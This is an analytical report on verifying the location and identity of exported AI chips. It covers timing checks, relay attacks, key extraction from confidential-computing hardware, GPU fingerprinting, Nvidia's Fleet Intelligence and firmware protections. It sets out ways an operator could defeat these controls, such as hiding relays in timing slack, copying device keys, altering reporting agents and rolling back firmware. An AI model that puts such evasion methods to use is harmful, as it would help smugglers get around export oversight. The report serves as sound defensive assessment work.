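For default 5G, the formula and the test results disagree. By the formula, some replies relayed over 3,900 km should still get through, but the verifier rejected every one from 2,000 km. Part of the reason is that the formula uses the fastest honest reply, and in default 5G only two of the 20,000 replies were that fast. The median honest reply took 40.25 ms, 16.15 ms below the threshold. With the median instead, the formula gives about 1,600 km, which fits the verifier's rejection of about half of the replies at 1,500 km.

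The two unusually fast replies can't explain the whole gap, however. Rajaraman and colleagues also measured the slack from the fastest one percent of replies, which gives 29.15 ms, or about 2,900 km, still well above 2,000 km. The rest of the gap probably comes from the formula's assumption that a relay's delay simply adds to the reply time. On default 5G it doesn't, because each reply has to wait for a turn to transmit. A delayed reply may still make the same turn and lose no time, or may just miss it and have to wait for the next one. In the simulation, a 750 km relay added less than 1 ms to the median reply time, although the fibre alone accounts for 7.5 ms, while a 2,000 km relay added nearly 22 ms instead of 20.

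The formula gives testers a useful first estimate but can't replace trying out relays. For default 5G, it was too pessimistic by a factor of about two. Even so, the simulated default 5G link would be a poor basis for a location check, since the verifier barely detected a 1,000 km relay.

The results for 5G CATS also depend on choices that neither the chip nor the verifier controls, such as the length of the time slots set by the network operator. The longest slots that Rajaraman and colleagues tried increased the hideable distance from 260 to 973 km, and the shortest reduced it to 165 km.

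### How far to trust the simulations

Each simulated cell served one chip, 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. In a real data centre, thousands of chips might share a cell, and Rajaraman and colleagues have not tested how many chips one cell could serve. Their simulator also lacks two 5G features that should make replies faster. Some of these simplifications improve the simulated results and others worsen them, so the researchers don't claim that a real cell would do better or worse.

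Rajaraman and colleagues allow the attacker to control the server's software, its power supply and the network, and to set up a false base station. But they assume that the package containing the chip and its radio resists tampering, and that a licensed carrier, never the chip's owner, runs the cell. If either assumption failed, good timing results would be weak evidence of the chip's location. The defence against a false base station, which is to compare the chip's report with the carrier's records, is untested. They also tried only one kind of relay, and they say a relay at the radio level would behave differently.

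Setting the threshold is also a problem, because the verifier must know how quickly honest chips at a site reply. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that it does, and leave open how to measure this without interference from the owner. If the owner can make replies look slow during the measurement, the verifier will set the threshold too high, and every later check will accept slower replies than it should.

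### Timing over power lines

PowerCATS, the earlier scheme that 5G CATS builds on, sends its challenges over power lines. Every chip needs power, but power lines are a noisy channel for precise timing because their electrical properties change whenever a nearby load switches on or off.

Rajaraman and colleagues ask how far a verifier could be from an honest chip and still tell it apart from an attacker's chip 3,000 km away. They assume the attacker's link runs at the speed of light with no other delay. The maximum distance is 1,410 km for 5G CATS and between 291 and 619 km for PowerCATS, depending on its settings. Default 5G fails at any distance because the verifier has to accept honest replies that take up to 56.40 ms, and the attacker's reply takes only 20 ms.

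The comparison favours 5G CATS, but it isn't like-for-like. The PowerCATS figures come from an equation that assumes no message waits in a queue, while the 5G CATS figures come from a simulation that includes waiting. The equation gives no distribution of honest reply times, so there is no slack value to put into the formula. PowerCATS also has no published test against relays of different lengths. Two people worked on both schemes, which is a reason to want an independent comparison. Neither scheme's timing figures come from a working chip.

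### Evidence from real networks

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), an article in favour of the bill, a small team demonstrated a timing-based location check on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The team built the prototype in a few weeks with readily available software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's landmarks were servers rented from Google's cloud service, so a verifier might not need to build its own.

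This is good evidence that a basic check is easy to build. It shows much less about whether the check can be defeated, because neither account describes an attempt to deceive the prototype or reports the variation in its honest replies, which the slack formula requires.

The Foundation for American Innovation also claims that timing methods are accurate to about 60 miles (97 km) in the median case and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". In an older simulation of 1,000 servers in fifteen European countries, Kohls and Diaz had a similar median error of 103 km but identified the right country only 92 percent of the time. If each wrong result led to an investigation, the other 8 percent would produce a lot of false alarms. Europe is a hard case because its countries are small and close together. A verifier in Singapore who only wants to rule out China has far more room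 for error.

Kohls and Diaz did better on the real Nym network, with a median error of 60 km. But the network's machines were ordinary servers whose operators had chosen to take part, and the attacks were all simulated. The median also describes typical honest servers, while an attacker would look for unusual cases. A method could locate most machines to within 60 km and still leave enough slack to hide a 1,000 km relay.

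The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's monitoring software, which also relies on timing, is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Most users of those services have little reason to deceive them. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which AI chip operators tried to defeat a timing check across many sites, which is the trial that would matter most to a regulator.

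### Why not use satellites?

GPS is weaker evidence of location than a timed check, even though satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it. The operator controls the receiver's surroundings and can feed it false signals, and the verifier has no independent measurement to compare with the report. In a timed check, the landmark makes the measurement with its own clock.

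IAPS also describes how researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Satellite signals are also weak and often don't reach the inside of a data centre, so an operator might need to run a cable from a rooftop antenna to the servers. That setup would give a dishonest operator a convenient place to interfere.

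Better satellite signals exist or are in development. IAPS mentions receivers that resist false signals, but these tend to need extra antennas or motion sensors that would hardly fit on an AI chip. Civilians can't use encrypted military signals. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the later IAPS outline suggests these as a supplement for data centres near a border. Authentication makes a signal harder to invent, but it doesn't necessarily stop someone from recording a genuine one and replaying it elsewhere, and IAPS warns that even encrypted signals might be open to this. A satellite reading is therefore most useful as an additional check, which gives the verifier a reason to investigate if it disagrees with the timing.

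### What a timing test has to measure

A good test starts with the number and position of the landmarks, because a chip anywhere inside the permitted circle passes without deception. Kohls and Diaz found that accuracy improved considerably as they increased the number of reference points per server from 10 to 80, and little after that. On the real network, 40 points gave almost the same accuracy as 80. These points were in random places, but a verifier can choose better ones. IAPS suggests a few landmarks each for regions far from any restricted country, such as South America, and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

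Estimates of how many landmark servers are needed vary. The 2024 IAPS report estimated several dozen at most, while Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The difference may partly reflect how precise the check has to be. A tester can narrow the range by switching off some of the landmarks in a trial and seeing which sites the verifier can no longer clear.

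The delays to expect when no one is cheating have to be measured in each region, because distance on a map predicts them poorly. IAPS found that a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back takes about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in that time, which is more than the distance between any two points on Earth, so the delay can't rule out any location.

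Slow connections are a bigger problem in permitted countries than in China, because the verifier mainly needs to confirm that compliant chips are where they are allowed to be. IAPS notes that in places with less developed networks, even messages between two domestic addresses may travel through another country. Some of the countries through which chips have allegedly reached China may have such networks, so a trial confined to well-connected data centres in Tokyo or Frankfurt would leave out the most important sites.

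Repeating the measurement helps because congestion can only add delay, so the fastest of several replies is the most informative. The IAPS outline uses about 20 messages per measurement, and Kohls and Diaz used 200. But if a line is congested all afternoon, 200 messages in a row may all be slow, so the test needs to cover different hours and days. It also needs a lot of data, because slack is the difference between an unusually slow honest reply and an unusually fast one, and both are rare. Even with 20,000 simulated checks, the estimate for default 5G depended on two replies.

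The tester should also measure response times while the chips are under heavy load. A chip may respond more slowly during a training run than when idle, and so may the CPU that passes on its messages. If the tester sets the threshold using idle chips, busy ones will fail, but if the threshold is based on the busiest chips, an attacker can keep a smuggled chip idle during the check and use the time saved to hide the delay added by a relay. Sending challenges at random times reduces this risk because the attacker would not know when to keep the chip idle.

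The tester can imitate relays without sending chips abroad by adding known delays to the replies of chips in approved places. Rajaraman and colleagues did this in simulation. The useful result is a curve showing the share of replies rejected at each relay length, as in their table, measured separately at each site and under different loads. Deciding how many failed checks should count as proof of a relay is part of the verifier's response.

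How much slack is acceptable depends on the distance to the place the verifier wants to rule out. For each of three distances, the table gives the slack that would hide a fibre relay of that length.

| Places to tell apart | Approximate distance | Slack that would hide a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Singapore and Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |

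Cables are longer than the straight-line distance, which gives the verifier some margin. The simulated slack of 5G CATS, 2.60 ms, would be small enough for Seoul and Qingdao and easily small enough for Singapore and Hainan. Both that slack and the 1.65 ms that corresponds to the best setting Rajaraman and colleagues tried would be too large for Gdansk.

More landmarks would help only up to a point, because even a landmark in the same building as the chip can't remove variation that arises inside the server or the radio link. A regulator would therefore need separate results for sites near borders. Most data centres are far from any restricted country, so an average across all sites would hide the problem, and a smuggler can choose a site that is close to one. Where the timing varies too much, the regulator would have to rely on something else, such as inspections at short notice.

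## Can the chip's identity be trusted when its operator holds the chip?

A fast reply locates the chip only if nobody has copied its device key. Usage reports and firmware attestations also depend on the key staying secret, because a signature made with a copied key is identical to one made by the chip.

Signing takes little computing power, so an ordinary computer left at an approved site could hold the keys of a thousand smuggled chips and sign responses for all of them. An assessor therefore needs to know whether anyone can extract one key and how much work each additional key takes.

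### What confidential computing was designed for

Most of the evidence on this question comes from confidential computing, which lets a company process sensitive data on a rented server without exposing it to the server's operator. The server's processor creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) and signs an attestation, which the customer checks before sending any data. Nvidia added a version for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to Tee and Happel, current methods of identifying a chip during location checks rely on the keys in this system.

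Location checks would use those keys against a different attacker, the chip's operator. Customers of confidential computing worry about hackers, rogue administrators and altered software. They depend on the cloud provider for physical security, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* (2026), but they choose that provider, and it would risk its business by attacking its own servers. A regulator can't choose who operates an exported chip.

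Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the system addresses and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The stated goals cover data in the server's memory and data on its way to the GPU, but Nvidia relies on encryption from Intel and AMD to protect the server's memory. Intel says that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy, and no protection against alteration, when an attacker has physical access. An assessor who read only Nvidia's white paper would expect more protection than the whole server provides.

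### What researchers extracted in 2025

Three groups of findings in 2025 showed how much this gap matters.

The WireTap attack exposed the attestation keys of older Intel server processors to an attacker with physical access and no more than $1,000 of equipment, according to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). Intel replied that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

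Battering RAM exposed protected data on Intel and AMD servers to an attacker with a device that KU Leuven priced at under €50 and limited access to the motherboard. SecurityWeek reports that both companies called physical attacks out of scope.

According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could use TEE.fail to steal keys from newer Intel and AMD servers, and both companies gave the same reply.

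None of the three is reported to have reached a GPU's own key. SecurityWeek correctly writes that an attacker could use the extracted keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, but those attestation keys belonged to the server's central processor (CPU). Chuang and colleagues could use them to make false statements about the CPU. They could also present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if that GPU were in their own.

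This limits what the findings mean for location checks. If the GPU signs the landmark's challenge and the CPU only passes messages along, as IAPS recommends, a leaked CPU key does not help an attacker forge the reply. If the verifier relies on the CPU to identify the GPU in the server, a leaked CPU key can defeat the check. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together and says attesting the GPU alone is not a complete solution for confidential computing. That is sensible for protecting a customer's data, but for a location check, a signature from the GPU alone may be better evidence because it depends on one fewer key.

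Usage controls are probably more exposed. Much of the software that directs a training run is on the CPU, so a verifier checking what a GPU has computed may also need trustworthy evidence from the CPU. Chuang and colleagues ran work without any TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. A record of chip use based on that attestation could be false even if every GPU key was safe.

The findings also show that untested cost estimates are unreliable. Earlier researchers had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did the work for less than a hundredth of that. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the weakness in current processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in service. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon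 6 among those affected.

Since the disclosure, some services that depend on TEEs have begun to check whether a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only individual processors they know to be in one. The first remedy would be circular for a location control, because it uses a server's location to decide whether to trust its key, and a location control uses the key to establish where the chip is.

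### How well a GPU protects its own key

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how confidential computing works on the H100. It concludes that Nvidia burns a unique, unchangeable identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. The GPU signs its attestations with a separate attestation key, which it derives by combining its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and a chain of further certificates leads to Nvidia's root certificate.

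The design is respectable on paper, but Nvidia keeps much of it secret, so the researchers had to piece it together from patents, a conference talk and the behaviour of the drivers. Their sources conflict on which of two security processors produces the attestation. Gu and colleagues say this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. It might matter against an attacker with a laboratory, if one processor has weaker physical protection.

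Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the chip's package. They argue that the layers inside are so dense that opening them is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, called such attacks "highly impractical" in the real world and noted that the GPU doesn't encrypt the memory inside its package. These are informed judgements about an ordinary cloud, but nobody in either study tried to open a GPU. Tee and Happel argue instead that someone with specialised laboratory instruments could potentially extract the keys, but they report no extraction from a GPU either.

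The risk of destroying a chip is useful protection against key extraction. An operator who ruins a chip to get its key can impersonate that chip, but this doesn't free a working chip for smuggling. The attack is worthwhile only if the chip survives, if the key also helps compromise other chips, or if the operator has undeclared chips that need an identity. A well-funded company could still afford to ruin dozens of chips while developing a less destructive method. Testers should therefore report both how many keys they extracted and how many chips still worked afterward.

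### Identifying a chip by its fingerprint

No two GPUs are perfectly identical, so Tee and Happel propose identifying each one by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their software makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the computing, race to update a shared counter many times. Small physical differences affect the order in which the updates happen, and the resulting list of counter values is the fingerprint.

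If a chip had only one fingerprint, the operator could record it and replay it from anywhere. The verifier therefore sends a number called a seed, which sets which parts of each multiprocessor are used and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before the sale, someone would run the software on each chip with many seeds and record the results. After the sale, the verifier would send one of those seeds that it had not yet used, time the reply, and compare it with the recorded result.

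Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. Each GPU ran the software ten times with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two, repeating this for the possible ways of dividing the runs. The closest fingerprint in the record belonged to the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time.

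The "up to 100%" figure in the paper's abstract comes from comparing two new runs with the record and keeping the closer match. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result extends down to 98.5 percent. In a separate test of 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

This is impressive for a first attempt with no new hardware and no machine learning. But an error rate of 1.5 percent, which is within the interval, would mean 15,000 mistakes in each round of checks on a million chips. The rate for a fleet that size may be even higher, because the interval describes repeated runs on the same 24 chips. The software could confuse any of 276 pairs among 24 chips, compared with about 500 billion pairs among a million. Tee and Happel expect that larger fleets would need more runs per chip.

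The test was also easier than a verifier's task. It always chose the closest of 24 known GPUs, so it would have matched even an unregistered chip to one of them. A verifier needs to know whether the answer came from the chip it challenged. That requires setting a limit on how much a fingerprint can differ from the recorded one, and testing that limit on chips whose fingerprints are not on record.

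Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on milliseconds. A 1 percent variation in run time would be 29 ms, enough to hide a relay of about 2,900 km, farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. An operator who made the software run 1 percent faster could hide a relay of about the same length. Tee and Happel recognise both dangers but publish no figures for how much the run time varies.

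The verifier could instead time a short signed reply and collect the fingerprint separately, with no strict deadline. But then a decoy with a copied key could answer the timed challenge while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from abroad. The fingerprint would show that the operator still had access to the chip, but not where the chip was.

Tee and Happel have not tested whether a GPU's fingerprint stays the same as the chip ages, after it is shipped or restarted, or when its temperature changes. If the fingerprint drifts, the verifier will either reject genuine chips or have to accept looser matches, which makes imitation easier. Testers could check this fairly cheaply by measuring the same chips at several temperatures, shipping them, and measuring them again after months of heavy use.

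Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can't imitate a fingerprint. The scheme works only if no one can calculate the right answer in time without the GPU. Tee and Happel developed their software largely by trial and error because the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary, so they can't explain in detail why imitation should be hard. They recommend repeated red-teaming and suggest preparing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who defeats one may still face others.

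The reserve programs and seeds would have to be measured on every chip before it was sold, because an operator could interfere with a first measurement made afterwards. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the test, monthly checks over five years would need about 23 minutes of measurement per chip, and hourly checks nearly 12 days. Chips already abroad have no trustworthy record, so someone would have to measure them under supervision.

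### Circuits built to identify a chip

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit designed to turn manufacturing variation into a value specific to one chip. In some designs, the circuit recreates a device key each time the chip starts, so the chip doesn't have to store the key while off. In others, it responds directly to many challenges, as Tee and Happel's software does using the GPU's ordinary circuits.

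"Unclonable" means that nobody can manufacture a second circuit with the same variation, but the circuit's output can still be copied. Once a chip has recreated its key, anyone who copies that key can produce valid signatures from anywhere. A circuit that answers challenges directly has no single key to steal, but an attacker who collects enough answers may learn to predict the rest.

| | Stored device key | PUF | Software fingerprint |
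|---|---|---|---|
| Source of identity | A secret number in the chip | Variation in a purpose-built circuit | Variation in the GPU's ordinary circuits |
| Use on existing chips | Yes, if they have a key | Only if they contain the circuit | Yes, after a supervised first measurement |
| Time to answer | Short | Potentially short | About 2.9 seconds |
| What an imitator needs | A copy of the key | A copy of the recreated key, or a way to predict answers | A way to predict answers in time |
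| After a compromise | A new key, if the design allows one | A new secret from the same circuit, if the design allows one | Another program, if someone recorded its results before the sale |

A purpose-built circuit has practical advantages over a fingerprint. Its designers can correct for temperature and ageing and make it respond quickly enough for a timed check. Because they know how it works, they can more easily study how someone might imitate it. But it must be built into the chip from the start, and the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical hardware changes. In the near term, regulators will therefore mostly have to rely on stored keys.

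### What a test of identity has to show

Testing should begin at the factory. If a machine there creates each chip's key, a copy may survive in a log or backup, where even a perfect laboratory examination of the chip would miss it. Nvidia burns its keys in during manufacture, but that doesn't establish whether the chip or a factory machine creates them, so an assessor would need access to the production line, its records and the people who run it. The assessor would also need the confidential design documents to find out where the key goes inside the GPU and which parts can use it, because a laboratory can't choose sensible targets without that information.

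Revocation means telling verifiers to stop accepting a key. Nvidia already has a service for this, which the verifier queries during attestation to check whether each certificate is still valid. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include a certificate's expiry date, its status and the reason for any revocation. To test the service, an assessor could report a test chip's key as stolen, without warning the staff, and measure how long it takes for every landmark to reject that chip's signatures.

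The drill would leave out the hardest part, learning that a key has leaked. Signatures made with a copied key look normal, and the operator has no reason to report the leak. The verifier might find out only from an inspector, an informant or a smuggled chip that turns up abroad.

Whether a GPU can regain a trustworthy identity after revocation depends on which secret leaked. If only the attestation key leaked, changing the firmware would give the GPU a new one. If the built-in secret leaked, the attacker could probably calculate the new attestation key too, and the GPU could never regain a trustworthy identity because its identity key is permanent. This hardly matters for a smuggled chip, but if a thief copied the keys from an honest data centre's chips, the owner would be left with expensive hardware that fails every check. The verifier therefore needs another way to clear such chips, such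 as inspections or replacement.

Whether one leaked key endangers other chips depends partly on what the verifier checks. In the deployments that Chuang and colleagues studied, the verifier checked whether it was dealing with a genuine processor, so an attacker could use one stolen key to pass off any machine as genuine. A location check should confirm that a particular registered chip has responded. A stolen key would then let an attacker impersonate only the chip it came from.

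If devices share a secret, an attacker who extracts it from one device can compromise the others. Chuang and colleagues describe a blockchain system called Secret in which all the validating servers held the same master key, so a successful attack on one server exposed the whole network's confidential data. An assessor should look for shared secrets in the chips, the firmware and the verifier's systems.

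The keys that sign certificates are even more useful to an attacker. Nvidia describes a hierarchy for its network switches in which a root authority certifies an intermediate one, which certifies a separate authority for each manufacturing facility, and these certify the individual devices. If its GPUs follow a similar pattern, someone who stole a facility's signing key could create convincing identities for chips that don't exist. Revoking that facility's authority would stop the forgeries but also invalidate every real chip it had certified. A register of sold chips reduces the danger because an invented chip has no entry, but only if the verifier checks the chip's exact public key against the register, not just that its certificate is valid.

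Identity tests also produce false alarms. According to Nvidia, some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory, because older drivers don't recognise the changed hardware. A verifier who looks only at the overall result would treat these genuine chips as suspect, so a trial should include repaired chips and record which part of the check failed.

Finally, testers should check whether two chips can pass for a single chip. With the maker's help, they could give both the same key, install one at the registered site and use the other elsewhere. The verifier may notice the conflict if both reply, but if the second chip doesn't reply, remote checks will probably never reveal it.

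The opposite trick, one device answering for many chips, is easier to test for. A verifier could ask every chip at a site to perform a demanding calculation at the same moment. A small computer holding the keys of a thousand chips could not finish all the calculations in time. However, the calculation has to take a very predictable amount of time, or the operator could forward it to the real chips elsewhere. An inspector on site can avoid that problem by disconnecting a few randomly chosen servers from every network, then asking their GPUs to sign a fresh challenge and run at full speed.

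## Can controls in software and firmware be switched off?

A secure device key is of little use if the software that requests a signature from the chip isn't running. In the main control that customers use today, that software runs on the operator's own server, so the operator can switch it off. A control in firmware is harder to remove because the chip starts only firmware that its maker has signed. An operator might still get around it with an old firmware version, a test mode or a stolen signing key.

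### What Fleet Intelligence reports

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), customers would choose whether to install the software, which would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as a tool for data centre managers to track power use, overheating and faults. It became generally available on 11 May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia, 2026).

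The program on each server, called an agent, reports to Nvidia's cloud service how busy the GPUs are, their power use and temperature, any errors, and the versions of their drivers and firmware. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change the server's settings, and has published its source code so that customers can check this. Customers see the results on a dashboard. Since version 1.5 they can also request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature shows that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia issued it, but not that the readings were true.

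The service also checks an attestation daily or on request, but only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia server compares them with expected values. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide says that the service supports Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, without attestation, although Hopper GPUs can produce attestations for confidential computing. The release notes also list support for two older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, which attestation does not cover either.

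The older chips matter because they appear in the smuggling cases. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an October 2026 indictment over servers containing A100 (Ampere) and H100 (Hopper) data-centre GPUs, along with two models of gaming card. Fleet Intelligence would have had to rely on what the agent reported for the A100s and H100s. The gaming cards are outside Fleet Intelligence's stated scope.

It is also unclear how the service establishes location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. In version 1.1, Nvidia told customers in its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* to assign servers to zones themselves. The agent now sets the zone, but Nvidia's *Usage* manual lists it as an optional label that the operator can enter when registering a server. A zone entered this way is only the operator's declaration. A measured delay could contradict a false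 declaration, but Nvidia's May 2026 description of the service doesn't mention delay measurements. An assessor would need to find out whether an auditor sees the operator's declaration or a measured delay.

### From an optional tool to a contractual duty

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. It will require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*). The company will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

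Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Nvidia's own cloud service. TecnoAndroid rightly points out that the number doesn't measure how well the tool works against diversion. We also can't tell what share of the affected providers' GPUs the tool covers without knowing how many they own.

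Nvidia has disclosed much less about what an assessor needs to know. It has described accuracy only by comparison with other internet-based location services. TecnoAndroid reports that the company has not said when the requirement starts or how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. No independent test of the tool against a dishonest operator appears to be public.

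Nvidia's manual supports the objection that an operator can remove the agent. The agent runs as an ordinary service that an administrator can stop, and it sends no more data once an operator unregisters the server. Management software normally has these features because people need them when they retire or repair a machine. When the tool was entirely optional, Jacobs thought it unlikely to be a meaningful control against smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

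Supporters can reply that a provider with a contractual duty to keep the agent running breaches its contract by removing it, whatever the reason, so Nvidia could refuse its next order without having to prove that any chips moved. That could be a serious threat. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must now join the programme to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped to get its customers approved for GPUs.

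The reply is convincing for a cloud operator that needs further supplies. It is much weaker for a reseller that plans to close after one shipment, and it doesn't apply to a buyer in China who never signed the contract. Even for the cloud operator, somebody has to notice the breach. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the software as a way for customers to prove where their chips are. If customers choose when to show their records, a missing report could go unseen until the next audit.

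If a chip is never registered, the system won't flag its reports as missing. Suppose a provider buys 10,000 GPUs, registers 9,000 and resells the rest. The dashboard would show 9,000 healthy chips and no warnings. Only a comparison with the sales records would reveal the other 1,000, so an assessor should check whether Nvidia makes that comparison for every delivery, including chips that providers buy second-hand.

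The duty would also need to cover how long records are kept. According to the user guide, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, and customers can change the period. Prosecutors allege that one smuggling operation, also described by Rajaraman and colleagues, ran from October 2022 to July 2025. With the default setting, an auditor who arrived in its final month would have found no records from roughly the first 21 months.

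An operator could also leave the agent running and alter what it sends. Nvidia describes the GPU as signing the evidence about its identity and configuration, but doesn't describe a similar signature on the other readings. A tester should therefore build a modified agent, have it report invented activity and a false zone from a test server, and see whether the service accepts them. Publishing the source code makes this test easier, but keeping it secret would do little to stop a capable operator, who controls the machine the agent runs on. If the service accepts the invented data even though the chip is attested, the attestation doesn't protect those readings.

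Accidental errors matter more once reporting becomes a legal or contractual duty. Nvidia's release notes for version 1.3 describe a fix for duplicate serial numbers on one Blackwell product, and those for version 1.4 describe a fix for servers that failed to send their initial inventory when the software could not detect one of their GPUs. These bugs are minor in a tool for managing temperatures, but in a location control the first could make genuine chips look cloned and the second could make a whole server appear to be missing.

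### What protects the firmware

A control in firmware runs inside the GPU, so the operator can't simply uninstall it, and secure boot should stop the chip from starting an altered copy. But a mistake in signed firmware could still let an operator run unapproved code, so an assessor has to test the signature check and look for such mistakes. A modern GPU contains several small processors with their own firmware. A check that covers the main one but not another that can access the same memory may protect very little.

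An operator may also try to roll back the firmware to an older version. Old versions have genuine signatures, and some contain flaws that the maker has since fixed. To prevent this, the chip can store a minimum version number that can only go up, and run nothing below it.

This protection depends on the maker raising the minimum version, which it may be reluctant to do because customers whose servers crash on a new version could then not return to the old one. A chip's minimum also changes only when the chip is updated, so an operator who never updates a diverted chip can keep using the flawed version without rolling anything back. The daily check in Fleet Intelligence could help on chips with attestation, since Nvidia says it confirms that each GPU's configuration is up to date. An assessor can test that claim by putting an old but genuine version on a test chip and seeing whether the check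 fails.

Factories and repair centres need debug access, meaning modes or connections that let engineers look inside a chip and bypass some of its protections. An attacker could exploit this access if a chip leaves the factory with it still open, or if they obtain the authorisation to reopen it. Makers sometimes also produce firmware or drivers with restrictions turned off for internal testing. If these carry a signature that ordinary chips accept, anyone who gets a copy can use them.

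The maker's private signing key is the most valuable target because anyone who has it can sign their own firmware for every chip that accepts the key. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys for dozens of its products. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that some of these keys had public counterparts permanently fixed in the hardware, so MSI could not replace them on computers it had already sold. A year earlier, thieves had taken two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, but these were for Windows software, not GPU firmware.

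| Protection | What an assessor inspects | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Which parts of the firmware the chip checks, and whether it does so at every start | The chip runs an altered file, or signed firmware lets an operator run unapproved code |
| Rollback prevention | Where the chip stores the minimum version, and how soon the maker raises it after a repair | The minimum can go down, or the maker leaves it below a version with a serious known flaw |
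| Debug access | Chips bought through ordinary channels, and the records of who can authorise access | A chip opens for debugging while it can still use its device key, or its attestation looks normal afterwards |
| Signing keys | Where the maker keeps the keys, how many people must approve a signature, and how it would replace a stolen key | One person can sign alone, or chips already sold can never stop trusting a stolen key |

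How serious a failure is depends on what the control is for. If a chip runs altered firmware but its attestation reveals the change, a verifier who only wants reports still learns that something is wrong. But a usage control meant to stop the chip has already failed, because the chip is computing without the restriction.

Some of these inspections can take place only at the chipmaker. An outside laboratory that tests only purchased chips could show that a chip rejects a thousand altered files and still miss that three employees share the password to the signing system.

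### Licences that work without a connection

A usage control can work without sending any reports. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed firmware that disables an AI chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The operator can carry the licence to the chip as a file, so the data centre needs no internet connection.

Petrie's design needs a chip that checks its firmware, prevents rollback, and has secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. He concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100 probably has all three, and estimated that existing chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat the design unless the hardware is changed, but thinks they might be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Reading documents is a reasonable way to decide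 whether a design is possible, but it can't show that the features would withstand an operator with physical access to the chip.

Adding licences to chips already in use is difficult because every firmware version that Nvidia released before the licence existed is signed and has no licence check. Operators can avoid needing a licence by not installing the update, and those who do install it have a strong reason to return to an older version. Nvidia would have to make the update permanently raise the minimum firmware version the chip accepts, and give owners a reason to install it, such as permission to buy more chips.

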